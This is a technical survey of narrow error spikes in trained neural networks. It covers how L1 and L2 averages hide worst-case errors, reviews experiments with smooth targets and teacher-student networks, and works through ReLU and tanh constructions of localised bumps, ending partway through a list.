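# Narrow spikes in trained neural networks that no training sample reveals

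## What a spike is and why average error can hide it

A spike, or bump, is a large change in a function's value inside a very small region of its inputs. Both neural networks and the functions they are trained to reproduce can contain spikes. Where only one of the two has a spike, the network's answer is badly wrong. The network may still fit all of its training data and score well on test data, since a region that small often contains no point from either set. The usual measures of accuracy can also hide the error because they average it over many inputs.

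### Learning a function from samples

In supervised learning, a researcher knows the value of an unknown function, the target function, at a finite number of inputs, the samples. From these the researcher builds a second function, the model, which should agree with the target at every input. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) notes that the target can take any value between the samples, so the task has no solution without further information. Researchers therefore make assumptions about the target, for example that it varies smoothly or has some symmetry.

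The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes deep learning as fitting a deep neural network to the samples with a gradient-based method. A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed activation function to each result. The last layer applies only weights and biases. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The depth of the network is the number of hidden layers, and its width is the number of units in the largest of them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so with a single input its graph consists of straight segments joined at corners.

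Training means searching for weights and biases that make a loss small. The standard loss for m samples is the mean squared error,

(1/m) · Σ (model(xᵢ) − target(xᵢ))²,

and it depends on the model only through its values at the m sample points. A network that brings this loss to zero, or to within numerical tolerance of zero, interpolates the data. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained many of their networks to a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0007 at the samples.

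Test error measures the same kind of discrepancy at inputs not used in training. Adcock and Dexter computed it on unusually large fixed sets of points, with 65,537 for functions of one variable and 1,863,937 for functions of eight. Even the larger set is sparse, since a full grid of that size would have only about six points along each of the eight axes.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A tall, narrow spike requires a large Lipschitz constant, so a known upper bound on the constant limits how tall a spike of a given width can be.

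### Three measures of the same error

Let e(x) be the model's output minus the target's at the input x, and let x range over the interval from 0 to 1. Three measures of e recur in the literature:

- The L1 error is the average size of the error, ∫ |e(x)| dx.
- The L2 error is the root of the average squared error, (∫ e(x)² dx)^(1/2).
- The L-infinity error, also called the uniform or worst-case error, is the largest value of |e(x)| at any input. (Strictly, the definition ignores sets of inputs with zero total length, which makes no difference for continuous functions.)

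Suppose a model is exactly right except on an interval of length 0.0001, where its error rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in a straight line back to 0. The L1 error is the area of this triangle, half of 0.0001 times 1, or 0.00005. The L2 error is the square root of the area under the squared error. That area is one third of the base times the squared height, about 0.000033, so the L2 error is about 0.0058. The worst-case error is 1. If the target's values range from 0 to 1, a tester who uses the L1 error will report an error of 0.00005 for a model that is wrong at one input by the target's entire range.

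The L2 error weights large errors more heavily, but it cannot tell a spike from a slight error spread over the whole interval:

| Error on the interval from 0 to 1 | L1 error | L2 error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error of 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| Triangle of height 1 and base 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0058 | 1 |
| Triangle of height 100 and base 0.00000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0058 | 100 |

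The slopes, however, differ. The constant error has a slope of zero, while the middle triangle rises with a slope of 20,000 and the last one with a slope of 20 billion.

As a spike narrows, its average error shrinks faster when the network has more inputs. For a general exponent p, the Lp error is the p-th root of the average of |e(x)|ᵖ. Berner and colleagues use bumps that fit inside a d-dimensional cube of side 2/M. The Lp error of such a bump is proportional to M^(−d/p), so each added dimension reduces the error even though the bump's height stays the same. In many dimensions, a spike can take up very little volume without being especially narrow. For example, a region one tenth as wide as the domain in each of ten directions takes up one ten-billionth of the domain's volume.

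A network's error can be acceptable by one measure and very large by another. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer that have the smallest weights among all such networks that pass exactly through the same noisy samples. Where two samples lie very close together with different labels, the line through them is steep, and the network can overshoot the labels before it turns back. As the number of samples grows, the average of |e|ᵖ stays within a constant multiple of the noise level, with high probability, for every p from 1 (the L1 measure) up to but not including 2. At p = 2 (the L2 measure) and above, it grows without limit. This growth does not occur when the samples are evenly spaced.

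Nor can a tester simply report the worst-case error instead. The largest error found among a finite set of test points is only a lower bound on the largest error anywhere, and it can hinge on a single point. In a comparison of networks that stand in for chemistry simulations, *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) reports maximum errors from two to more than ten times as large as the error at the 99th percentile, and calls the maximum statistically unstable. (Outliers of this sort need not be narrow spikes, and their size depended more on the dataset than on the type of network.)

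Proving a worst-case bound requires more than training and validation scores. The error analysis in *Latent Inversion of Material Coefficients from Boundary Data via Finite Tests* (2026) requires a network to be accurate at every input, and the paper notes that training and validation mean squared errors do not certify this by themselves. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) derives a uniform bound on the error of the network's gradient from accuracy at the samples, but it also assumes that the functions are smooth enough and that every input is near a sample. It acknowledges that the smoothness constants of a trained network are rarely available in closed form and that checking how well the samples cover the inputs takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions.

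### A spike in the model and a spike in the target

The triangular error above can arise in two ways. The spike is in the model when the target is flat but the trained network has a bump. Adcock and Dexter plotted such a spike near x = 0.2334 in a network they had trained on noiseless data. The spike can also be in the target, which then has a bump that the network misses. Berner and colleagues observed this when they trained a student network on samples of a teacher network whose spikes fell between the samples. The error curve is the same in both cases except for its sign, and all three measures have the same values.

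Spikes in the model and spikes in the target have different causes. A spike in the model comes from the network's weights, which depend on the architecture, the starting values and the training procedure, so a different training run on the same samples might not produce it. A spike in the target exists before training. If no sample falls on it, the data are the same as they would be without the spike, so no training procedure can detect it from the data alone.

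Spikes in the model and spikes in the target need different remedies. Anyone who has the network's weights can look for a spike in the model without evaluating the target again. In *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) compute guaranteed bounds from the network's weights and layers, because values at finitely many points say too little about a network that may contain highly localised features. A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant would also rule out the steepest spikes in the model. Neither method reveals a spike in the target. Finding one requires more samples in the right place or outside knowledge, such as a physical law that limits how fast the true quantity can vary. A spike that the model and target share is not an error, so limiting the network's steepness can do harm if it prevents the network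 from reproducing a spike that belongs to the target.

### Spikes on training samples, and errors far from the data

Some spikes occur at the training samples themselves. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) consider models that fit noisy data by adding narrow spikes to a smooth curve. The smooth part follows the target, and a spike at each sample connects it to the noisy label. Such a model fits all the noise and can still have a nearly optimal average error, because the spikes occupy so little space. Ordinary ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width do not achieve this, and Haas and colleagues had to add small, rapid fluctuations to the activation function. These spikes resemble the ones above in shape, but they are easy to find because they occur at known training inputs. A tester need only compare the model's output at a sample with its output a short distance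 away. The overshoots that Joshi and colleagues describe are closer to this report's subject because, although noisy samples cause them, their peaks extend beyond any label in the data.

Errors far outside the range of the data are a separate problem. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that a ReLU network's output quickly becomes linear along any straight line leading away from the origin once it leaves the training range, so the network diverges from a curved target. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces this to the network's outermost linear pieces, which continue indefinitely. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) found in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same structure almost always makes classifiers highly confident far from the data. These errors are broad, so a few test points outside the range will usually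 reveal them, and a user can check whether a new input lies outside. However, distance from the data is an imperfect warning. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), one network's worst error on an input outside the region spanned by the training inputs was 15.6 times its mean error, but other inputs outside that region did not necessarily produce large errors.

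### When the average is the right measure

Average error is the right measure when future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, nobody selects them to exploit the model's weaknesses, and the harm from an error is proportional to its size (or to its square, for the L2 error). A firm that forecasts hourly electricity demand under these conditions can tolerate the triangular spike, because it affects only one query in 10,000 and the average already accounts for it. Average accuracy is also far easier to guarantee. Berner and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for L2 accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of input variables, whereas uniform accuracy can require exponentially many. Raising the exponent p in the Lp error gives more weight to the worst errors, which provides measures between average and worst-case error. But *Probabilistically Robust Learning*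 (2022), which discusses such measures for small perturbations of an input, reports that they are hard to compute during training and that the exponent has no clear relation to the resulting robustness.

Security checks don't meet the second condition. An attacker who wants to pass a face-recognition check, one of the examples in Berner and colleagues, needs only one input that works and can keep searching for it, so it doesn't matter how rarely that input would occur by chance.

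A change in the distribution of inputs can raise a network's average error even if the network stays the same. When inputs are spread evenly over the interval, the triangular spike contributes 0.00005 to the average error. If all the inputs instead fall on the base of the triangle, the average error becomes 0.5, ten thousand times as much.

Numerical solvers are a less obvious case, because a small average error at one stage of a calculation can permit a large error at the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, examined networks that solve differential equations. The training loss measures the residual, which is how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation. For the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which describes the best way to steer a system, they constructed a case with n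 state variables in which the Lp residual can be arbitrarily small while the error in the solution is arbitrarily large, for every p up to n/4. With eight or more state variables, that range includes the usual L2 loss. For a wide class of these equations, a small worst-case residual guarantees an accurate solution.

Some simulations also feed a network's output back in as part of its next input, so its errors affect which inputs it receives later. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested fourteen trained networks in such a simulation and counted the steps before it failed. The configuration with the worst error on held-out data (0.150) lasted a median of 75 steps, while the one with the best (0.023) lasted 21. This is poor evidence about spikes, because the networks formed two families with different training ranges, and the families differed in both error and survival.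 It does suggest that average error on a fixed test set can be a bad guide to how a model will perform when its outputs affect its later inputs.

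## Spikes found in experiments with trained networks

Researchers must know the target's value between samples to see a spike there, so experiments use targets that can be evaluated anywhere, either a formula or a second network that serves as the teacher. Berner and colleagues write that training often yields networks that are accurate on average but typically have some regions of large error. They support this with a plot of their own, the experiments of Adcock and Dexter, and those in *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021). These experiments did not all measure the same thing, and only some found a spike in the model.

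### Spikes in networks trained on a smooth function

Adcock and Dexter set out to test whether trained networks reach the accuracy that approximation theory promises. Several of their experiments use a target with one input x between −1 and 1, of the form

f(x) = log(sin(10Kx) + 2) + sin(Kx).

The curve oscillates about three times over the interval when K = 1 and about 32 times when K = 10. It is smooth in both cases, so any narrow jump in the output of a network trained on it is a spike produced by the network.

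They drew the training inputs at random, usually about 1,000 or fewer, and supplied the exact values of f. The networks were fully connected ReLU networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. They trained the weights with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, in single precision (about seven significant digits). Training stopped when the loss fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷ or after 50,000 passes through the data.

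Two of the plotted networks have 20 hidden layers and reached the loss tolerance. The one with 200 units per layer has a single spike near x = 0.2334. The one with 800 units per layer has several spikes across the interval and estimates f poorly at individual points. The narrower network has roughly 800,000 weights and the wider one has over 12 million, both far more than the number of samples.

The test grid was dense enough to detect quite narrow spikes. Near x = 0.2334, its 65,537 points lie about 0.00005 apart, while 1,000 random training inputs would lie 0.002 apart on average, so there are about 40 test points for each training sample. But Adcock and Dexter used the grid to compute the L2 error, not the maximum error, and they do not report the spike's height or width. The single spike in the 200-unit network is closer to an error that average accuracy would hide than the errors in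 the 800-unit networks, whose average L2 error on the grid also diverged.

Adcock and Dexter call the effect a numerical instability, which suggests rounding error, but their tests in double precision (about 16 digits) do not settle whether rounding is the cause. They list rounding, overflow, underflow, overfitting and the difficulty of training large networks as possible reasons why their larger networks stopped improving. With double precision, a loss tolerance of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and up to 200,000 passes through the data, some networks became more accurate on the smooth target with K = 1, while the one with 20 hidden layers became less accurate. Double precision was slow, so they tried it on only a few problems and architectures, and they report no double-precision rerun of the two networks with spikes.

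A user can't rely on the largest weight as a warning of spikes, since many modest weights can add up to a steep slope. Adcock and Dexter compared networks ten times as wide as they were deep with networks forty times as wide as deep, all trained on the target with K = 10. The largest weights were of similar size in both groups, although only the wider networks had severe artifacts. In the networks with 20 layers of 800 units, the largest weight or bias stayed below 2 on average. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate networks with spikes from those without, because the narrower group includes the 200-unit network with the spike at 0.2334 and the weight sizes are averages over many runs. In Adcock and Dexter's experiments with eight input variables, the weights of the wider networks did grow with depth as the sample grew, and the average error of the wider, deeper networks diverged.

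The starting weights are a possible confounder for the widest network. Adcock and Dexter drew them with a variance of 0.01 at every width. He initialization, a common rule, uses a variance of 2/N for a layer of N units, which keeps signals at about the same size from one ReLU layer to the next. This gives 0.01 for 200 units but 0.0025 for 800 units, so the 800-unit network started with four times the recommended variance. At that variance, signals roughly double at each layer and grow by a factor of about a million over 20 layers. The network's many spikes may therefore come more from its starting weights than from its width. This explanation does not apply to the 200-unit network, which started with the recommended variance. Its width was also ten times its depth, at the top of the range (five to ten times) that Adcock and Dexter found to perform better.

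A network can learn a smooth target without spikes. For analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes f, Adcock and Dexter prove that some architecture and training procedure gives a worst-case error that shrinks exponentially as a certain measure of complexity grows, and this measure can grow roughly as the square root of the number of samples. In their construction, the network's inner layers reproduce fixed polynomials, and training adjusts only the output layer, with a penalty on its weights. They do not claim that this procedure is practical or numerically stable. Their result does imply that enough samples determine such a target closely at every input, so any remaining spike comes from how the network was built and trained.

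### A similar error in double precision

The plot by Berner and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They took the same family of targets with K = 5, on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and trained a ReLU network with 21 hidden layers of 50 units each on 1,000 random samples. They wrote their own code, used double precision throughout and made 5,000 passes through the data.

The trained network had an L1 error of 0.0028 and a worst-case error of 0.19, 68 times as large. The target ranges over about 3 units, so the worst error is about 6 percent of that range. If the error is triangular, its base can be no wider than 0.03, because a wider triangle would by itself exceed the reported L1 error.

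A rough calculation shows that the target curves too little between samples to explain the network's worst error. The target's second derivative is at most about 2,525 in absolute value, so a straight line between neighbouring samples a distance h apart misses the target by at most 2,525 · h²/8. At the average spacing of 0.001, this is about 0.0003. The largest gap among 1,000 random points is typically about 0.0075, and even there the line would be off by less than 0.02. The network's worst error is about ten times that, so joining the samples with straight lines would have given a much smaller worst-case error than training did.

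This result weakens the case for rounding as the general cause, since it did not involve single precision. But it comes from one plotted network, and Berner and colleagues do not report that network's final training loss, so the published figures do not establish that it fitted every training sample near its worst error. If it missed one of those samples, the sample would reveal the error, which would then be an ordinary failure to fit.

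### A student that missed its teacher's spikes

Berner and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment with teachers and students. They generated 40 teacher networks for each number of inputs by drawing every weight and bias at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The teachers had four hidden layers of 32 units. The students also had four hidden layers, with 32, 512 or 2,048 units in each, so every student was large enough to copy its teacher exactly.

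They trained students on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 random samples for each of 40 teachers with one input and 40 with three. For each teacher and sample size, they used three widths, three batch sizes (the number of samples behind each update of the weights) and three random seeds. This gives 2 × 40 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 8,640 training runs.

For each of the nine combinations of width and batch size, they averaged the error over the three seeds and kept the result for the teacher with the largest average. They reported the smallest of these nine values, which is the error of the best training configuration on its hardest teacher rather than the typical error over these runs. They point out that adding teachers generally increases this number and adding training methods generally lowers it. This statistic is sensible for illustrating their theorem on sampling, which concerns the best method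 on the worst target, but it does not measure how often a student goes wrong.

In these results the worst-case error was clearly larger than the L1 and L2 errors. Berner and colleagues plotted one student in detail, trained on 100 samples:

| Measure | Error of the plotted student |
|---|---|
| L1 | 0.00024 |
| L2 | 0.00039 |
| Worst-case | 0.0027 |

The spikes in this case are in the teacher network, and the student network does not learn them because they fall between the training samples. The plot therefore does not support the claim that trained networks develop spikes of their own, although it appears in the same paper as Berner and colleagues' plot of the smooth target.

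It is also a mild case. The worst-case error is about seven times the L2 error. If the spike is roughly triangular, its base is at most about 0.06 wide, because a single triangular error of that height and width would account for the whole L2 error. The largest gap among 100 random points on an interval of length 1 is typically about 0.05, so a spike does not have to be extraordinarily narrow to fall between the samples.

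With one input, the worst-case error appeared to level off as Berner and colleagues added samples. Spikes missed by the samples are a less convincing explanation in this case, because the average gap between 100,000 samples is 0.00001 and a spike of the width just described would contain thousands of them. Imperfect training seems a likelier reason for the plateau, but the published errors do not show how much came from features the student networks failed to reproduce and how much from features they added.

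### Maximum error with fifty inputs

Fiedler and colleagues are the third source for the claim about regions of large error, and the only one of the three to measure maximum error for networks with many inputs. They mainly study how to recover a network's weights from its inputs and outputs. Their teacher networks had 50 inputs, ten outputs and random weights, and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, instead of the ReLU.

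As a baseline, they trained a student with the teacher's architecture by stochastic gradient descent, starting from random weights. The number of training samples was 50² times the number of units, or 250,000 for a network of 100 units. They tested each student on 100,000 random inputs and computed two quantities. The first is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared teacher outputs. The other is

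largest |student − teacher| ÷ largest |teacher|,

with both maxima taken over the test inputs.

Fiedler and colleagues write in their introduction that a student trained in this way will generally have a good mean squared error while its uniform error levels off at a less satisfactory value. But in their results, they report that standard training did not achieve a small error on either measure for any architecture they tested. This is evidence that the students had not learned their teachers well, and it doesn't show that any student was accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a narrow region. The maximum error over random test points also doesn't show the shape of the error around the worst point.

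When they started the same student from weights estimated by their own method, both errors fell sharply. In a separate test, they supplied exact information about the weights and fitted only the remaining parameters, and both errors fell close to zero with as few as 1,000 samples. The architecture was therefore adequate, and the baseline's large maximum error came from training. Their method queries the teacher at closely spaced points to estimate its second derivatives, so it cannot be used with a fixed set of data. It also fails for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

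Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further for networks with one hidden layer in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*. They prove that an algorithm can recover all the weights and biases, with high probability, even when the number of units approaches the square of the number of inputs. A student with exactly its teacher's parameters gives the same output at every input, so it cannot contain a hidden spike. The guarantee requires a smooth activation function, random weights that point in well-separated directions, a known number of units and noiseless outputs from the teacher at any input the algorithm queries. The result covers a special procedure and does not show how often ordinary training produces spikes.

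### How common the spikes are

| Experiment | Inputs | Test points | Source of the localised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth target, 20 layers of 200 units | 1 | 65,537 | Spike in the model |
| Smooth target, 21 layers of 50 units | 1 | 16,777,216 | Error in the model; fit to nearby samples not reported |
| ReLU teacher and student, 100 samples | 1 | 16,777,216 | Spike in the target |
| Tanh teacher and student | 50 | 100,000 | No spike identified |

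These experiments show that a trained network can have a spike even with noiseless data, a smooth target and a standard training method, but not how often this happens. Adcock and Dexter write that most of their networks were numerically stable and approximated the target well, whereas Berner and colleagues write that regions of large error are typical. The two statements are compatible because neither group defined a spike by height and width or counted the networks that had one.

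The evidence for the more reassuring statement is also limited. Adcock and Dexter cite the spread of L2 errors over 20 runs on a discontinuous function of two variables, and plots of 20 runs for each of several architectures on a smooth function of one variable. A narrow spike could go undetected in the L2 errors. Even if none of the 20 plotted runs of an architecture had a spike, the true rate of spikes could be as high as one network in seven, at the 95 percent confidence level and assuming independent runs. The runs varied the samples, but every network used the same random seed for its starting weights. Adcock and Dexter note that a fuller study would average over many seeds.

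Selection also affects the plots. Adcock and Dexter chose theirs to illustrate instability, and Berner and colleagues chose the smooth-target plot as an illustrative example and the student according to its worst-case error. All the plotted cases have one input, so we cannot infer from them whether networks with fifty inputs would have more or fewer spikes. Samples in high dimensions have far more room between them, but these experiments do not show whether training fills that room with spikes. All the networks were fully connected, so the experiments did not cover convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

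Every worst-case error in these studies is only a lower bound, and how close it comes to the true maximum depends heavily on the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues used 2²⁴ random test points, about 16.8 million. With one input, a spike one millionth as wide as the interval would contain about 17 of them on average, so the search would almost certainly find it. With three inputs, the same number of points is equivalent to a grid with 256 points along each axis. A cube-shaped spike 1/256 as wide as the domain would contain one test point on average, and would have about a 37 percent chance of containing none. Fiedler and colleagues used 100,000 test points with 50 inputs, so any region that contains a random input with probability 1 in 100,000 would have the same 37 percent chance of containing no test points.

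## How a network's units combine to form a spike

The graph of a ReLU unit with one input is flat on one side of a corner and sloped on the other. A network forms a spike by combining several units so that their slopes cancel everywhere except in a small region. The constructions below use weights that mathematicians chose by hand, so they establish which spikes a network can represent, but not whether training finds such weights.

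### A triangle from three units

With one input, three units are enough. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a survey of the functions that networks can represent, gives a formula for a triangular "hat" of height 1. If its corners p₁, p₂ and p₃ are evenly spaced, a distance h apart, the formula becomes

hat(x) = (1/h) · ReLU(x − p₁) − (2/h) · ReLU(x − p₂) + (1/h) · ReLU(x − p₃).

The triangular error used as an example earlier had height 1 and base 0.0001, so h is 0.00005. With its left corner at 0.5, it is

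hat(x) = 20,000 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 40,000 · ReLU(x − 0.50005) + 20,000 · ReLU(x − 0.5001).

| x | Unit with corner at 0.5 | Unit with corner at 0.50005 | Unit with corner at 0.5001 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50005 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5001 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | −3,998 | 1,998 | 0 |

At x = 0.6 the units still contribute thousands each, but the contributions cancel exactly.

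No single weight has to be as large as 20,000. For any positive a, ReLU(a · x) equals a · ReLU(x), so a network can split the factor into two weights of about 141, one before the unit and one after it. It can also add up many copies of the same unit, or pass the hat function through further layers, since five successive factors of 7.25 multiply to about 20,000.

A network with one input and one hidden layer of 300 units can hold 100 separate hats, each with its own position, width and height. A deeper network can produce many more corners from the same number of units. *Neural Network Approximation* describes repeatedly feeding a hat on the interval from 0 to 1 into a copy of itself, which doubles the number of teeth each time. Ten hidden layers of two units each give 512 teeth of height 1, with slopes of 1,024 and no coefficient larger than 4. But the teeth are not independent, so such a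 network can produce only a small part of the functions with that many corners.

### A bump in several inputs

If a network has two inputs, a hat that depends on only one of them is a ridge running across the whole domain. To make a bump that is small in every direction, Berner and colleagues start with a simplified hat that leaves out the third unit:

Λ(t) = M · ReLU(t − y + 1/M) − 2M · ReLU(t − y).

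This function is zero up to y − 1/M, rises to 1 at y, and then falls without end. They take one such hat for each of s inputs, add them, subtract s − 1 and apply a ReLU:

bump(x) = ReLU(Λ₁(x₁) + … + Λₛ(xₛ) − (s − 1)).

At the centre every hat equals 1, so the bump equals s − (s − 1) = 1. No hat exceeds 1, so if any one of them is zero or negative, the sum of all the hats is at most s − 1. Subtracting s − 1 then leaves zero or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. The bump can therefore be positive only inside a cube of side 2/M, where every input lies within 1/M of its value at the centre. Each hat keeps falling on its right side, but this only makes the total more negative.

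Here is the calculation for two inputs, with the centre at (0.5, 0.5) and M = 10:

| Input | First hat | Second hat | Sum minus 1 | Bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.55, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Within the square of side 0.2, the formula reduces to 1 minus M times the sum of the distances along each axis, so the bump occupies only a diamond. For example, the bump is zero at (0.55, 0.55), although that point lies well inside the square. In s dimensions the diamond fills 1/s! of the cube, which is half for two inputs, a sixth for three, and less than a trillionth for fifteen.

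A bump that depends on s inputs needs only 2s units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, or 31 in all for fifteen inputs. Two networks of the same depth can run side by side and add their outputs, so a few dozen extra units could give an accurate network a spike without changing its output elsewhere. If the network has more than s inputs, the bump does not depend on the others and extends across the domain in those directions.

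### Why one hidden layer is not enough

Berner and colleagues write that only ReLU networks with more than two layers (more than one hidden layer, since they count the output layer) can represent a nonzero function that vanishes outside a bounded region. This is true for networks with two or more inputs, but the three-unit hat is a counterexample for a single input. Their theorems are unaffected because they cover only networks with at least two hidden layers.

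*Neural Network Approximation* includes a short proof that a network with two inputs and one hidden layer cannot produce a spike that is zero everywhere outside a small region. Each unit bends the output along an infinite straight line, and the bend has the same strength along the whole line. If several units share a line, their bends add up and count as one. Every line leaves the region and, somewhere outside it, passes through a point that lies on no other line. If the output is zero outside the region, it is flat around that point, so there is no bend there and therefore none anywhere along the line. This holds for every line, so the output is a single plane, and a plane that is zero outside the region is also zero inside it.

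With more inputs, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the argument still holds. It also applies to a bump inside the unit square, because any line that crosses the bump also crosses the rest of the square. With one input, though, a unit bends the output at a single point, and all three points can lie within the spike.

A second hidden layer removes the obstacle. Each of its units applies a ReLU to a combination of the first layer's outputs. Where that combination is negative, the unit outputs zero, so the first layer's bends disappear there. The region where it is positive can have a closed outline, such as the diamond.

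The obstacle applies only to exact bumps. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) recall in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. A network with one hidden layer can therefore have a near-perfect spike if small nonzero outputs are allowed elsewhere. In the plane, for example, such a network can average 100 ridges that cross at the same point in different directions, which takes 300 units. The output is 1 at the crossing and 0.01 on each ridge once the ridges have separated.

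Brunck and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden layers can exactly reproduce the function of any ReLU network, whatever the number of inputs. An earlier conjecture implied that some functions of fifteen inputs would need four hidden layers. The theorem does not limit the width, so a network with two hidden layers may still need more units than a deeper one.

A network with two inputs can form many bumps with a modest number of units. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks from the Hierarchical Basis Perspective* (2021) considers linear finite element functions, which are piecewise linear surfaces over a mesh of triangles. Two hidden layers with at most 15N units each can reproduce any such surface with N adjustable values on a uniform mesh. Raising one value creates a pyramid-shaped bump around one mesh point, so 15,000 units per layer are enough for 1,000 bumps with independently chosen heights.

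### How tall a bump the weights allow

The constructions so far put no limit on the weights. Berner and colleagues also work out how tall a bump can be when there is one. Let L be the number of layers of weights, one more than the number of hidden layers, and let B be the width of each hidden layer, with B at least 3s. The limit c applies to each layer's weights, and separately to its biases, through the norm

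(Σ |weight|^q)^(1/q) ≤ c.

When q is infinite, this means that no single weight or bias may exceed c in absolute value. For q of 2 or more, they prove that the network can hold a bump of half-width 1/M and height

λ/(M · s), where λ is at least c^L · B^((L−1)(1−2/q)) / 12.

The spike gets most of its height from the later layers. The first two hidden layers build a bump with the final shape but a low peak, and every unit of the second hidden layer outputs an identical copy of it. Each unit in the next layer sums all B copies with weight c. Since the bump is never negative, the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged. The layer multiplies the height by c · B (for infinite q) without changing the width, and so does each layer after it. The output layer adds the copies once more and can flip the sign, which turns the bump into a dip.

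Take fifteen inputs, a half-width of 0.001 (M = 1000), seven layers of weights, 45 units per hidden layer and no weight above 2. Each later layer multiplies the height by 2 × 45 = 90:

| Layer | Height of the bump |
|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | 0.002 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.18 |
| Fourth hidden layer | 16.2 |
| Fifth hidden layer | 1,458 |
| Sixth hidden layer | 131,220 |
| Output | 11,809,800 |

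The general formula guarantees a height of about 5.9 million for this case, half the actual height, because it also has to cover widths that are not a multiple of 3s. The cube that contains the bump takes up about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ of the domain.

A spike much smaller than 12 million can still spoil a prediction, and it requires much smaller weights. With no weight above 0.2, the same construction gives a spike of height 1.18. A weight of 0.2 is about typical at the start of training, since He initialization gives weights a standard deviation of 0.21 in a layer of 45 units.

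How much a layer amplifies a bump depends on how its weights are arranged. In the later layers of the construction, all the weights have the same sign, so 45 equal contributions of 0.2 multiply the bump by 9. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the factor would typically be about 1.3. This is why the largest weight was a poor predictor of spikes in Adcock and Dexter's experiments.

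A limit on the sum of squared weights (q = 2) is much stricter, because the bump's height is then c^L/(6 · M · s), which does not depend on the layer width B. With c = 2 and the other numbers as before, the bump reaches only 0.0014. A height of 1 requires c to be about 5.1, which is still not large, since a 45-by-45 matrix drawn by He initialization has a norm of about 9.5.

### Narrower bumps are lower

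For fixed limits on the weights, the height λ/(M · s) is proportional to the width. In the example with weights up to 2, a half-width of 0.001 allows a height of 11.8 million, one millionth allows 11,800, and one billionth allows 11.8. The slope along each axis is about 12 billion in all three cases.

No arrangement of the weights can avoid this trade-off, because the limits also cap the network's Lipschitz constant. Berner and colleagues bound the constant by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances. The ReLU never stretches them. For q up to 2, the bound is c^L. For infinite q and a single output, it is c^L times B^(L−1) times the square root of the number of inputs, or about 4 trillion in the example. The height of a bump that is zero outside a cube of half-width 0.001 is at most 0.001 times this bound, or about 4 billion. The construction's bump is about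 350 times shorter than that, so taller bumps may be possible, but their maximum height is still proportional to their width.

The ceiling is too high to be reassuring for networks of ordinary size. In the example, the height does not drop to 1 until the half-width is below 0.0000000001. A spike that thin is narrower than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.5, so almost no single-precision input would land on it.

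If nothing limits the slopes, height need not fall with width in this way. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) examines a family of steep, non-overlapping bumps on the interval from 0 to 1, in which the height of the j-th bump shrinks only as 1/(log log j). By that formula, the millionth bump would still be about 0.4 high.

The family has a small Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs at the data points. Statisticians use it to bound the gap between training error and average test error. It is small here because at most one bump, of limited height, is active at any data point. However, the same family can be extremely large in the uniform norm, since any two of its bumps differ substantially somewhere. A class of functions can therefore have a small Rademacher complexity and still contain a great many different spikes.

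### Bumps from tanh units

The ReLU constructions rely on the function being exactly zero for negative inputs and multiplying positive inputs by the same factor, however large they are. The tanh function has neither property. Its values stay between −1 and 1, and it is analytic, so a network of tanh units that is zero throughout any region, however small, is zero everywhere, which rules out an exact bump.

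Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, get around this with a bump whose tails are too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. They build it in four stages:

1. The first hidden layer has two tanh units for each input, with shifted centres. The difference between the two is a smooth, broad hump.
2. The second hidden layer averages the humps and subtracts a threshold just below their peak. The result is slightly positive in a small cube around the centre and slightly negative outside a somewhat larger cube.
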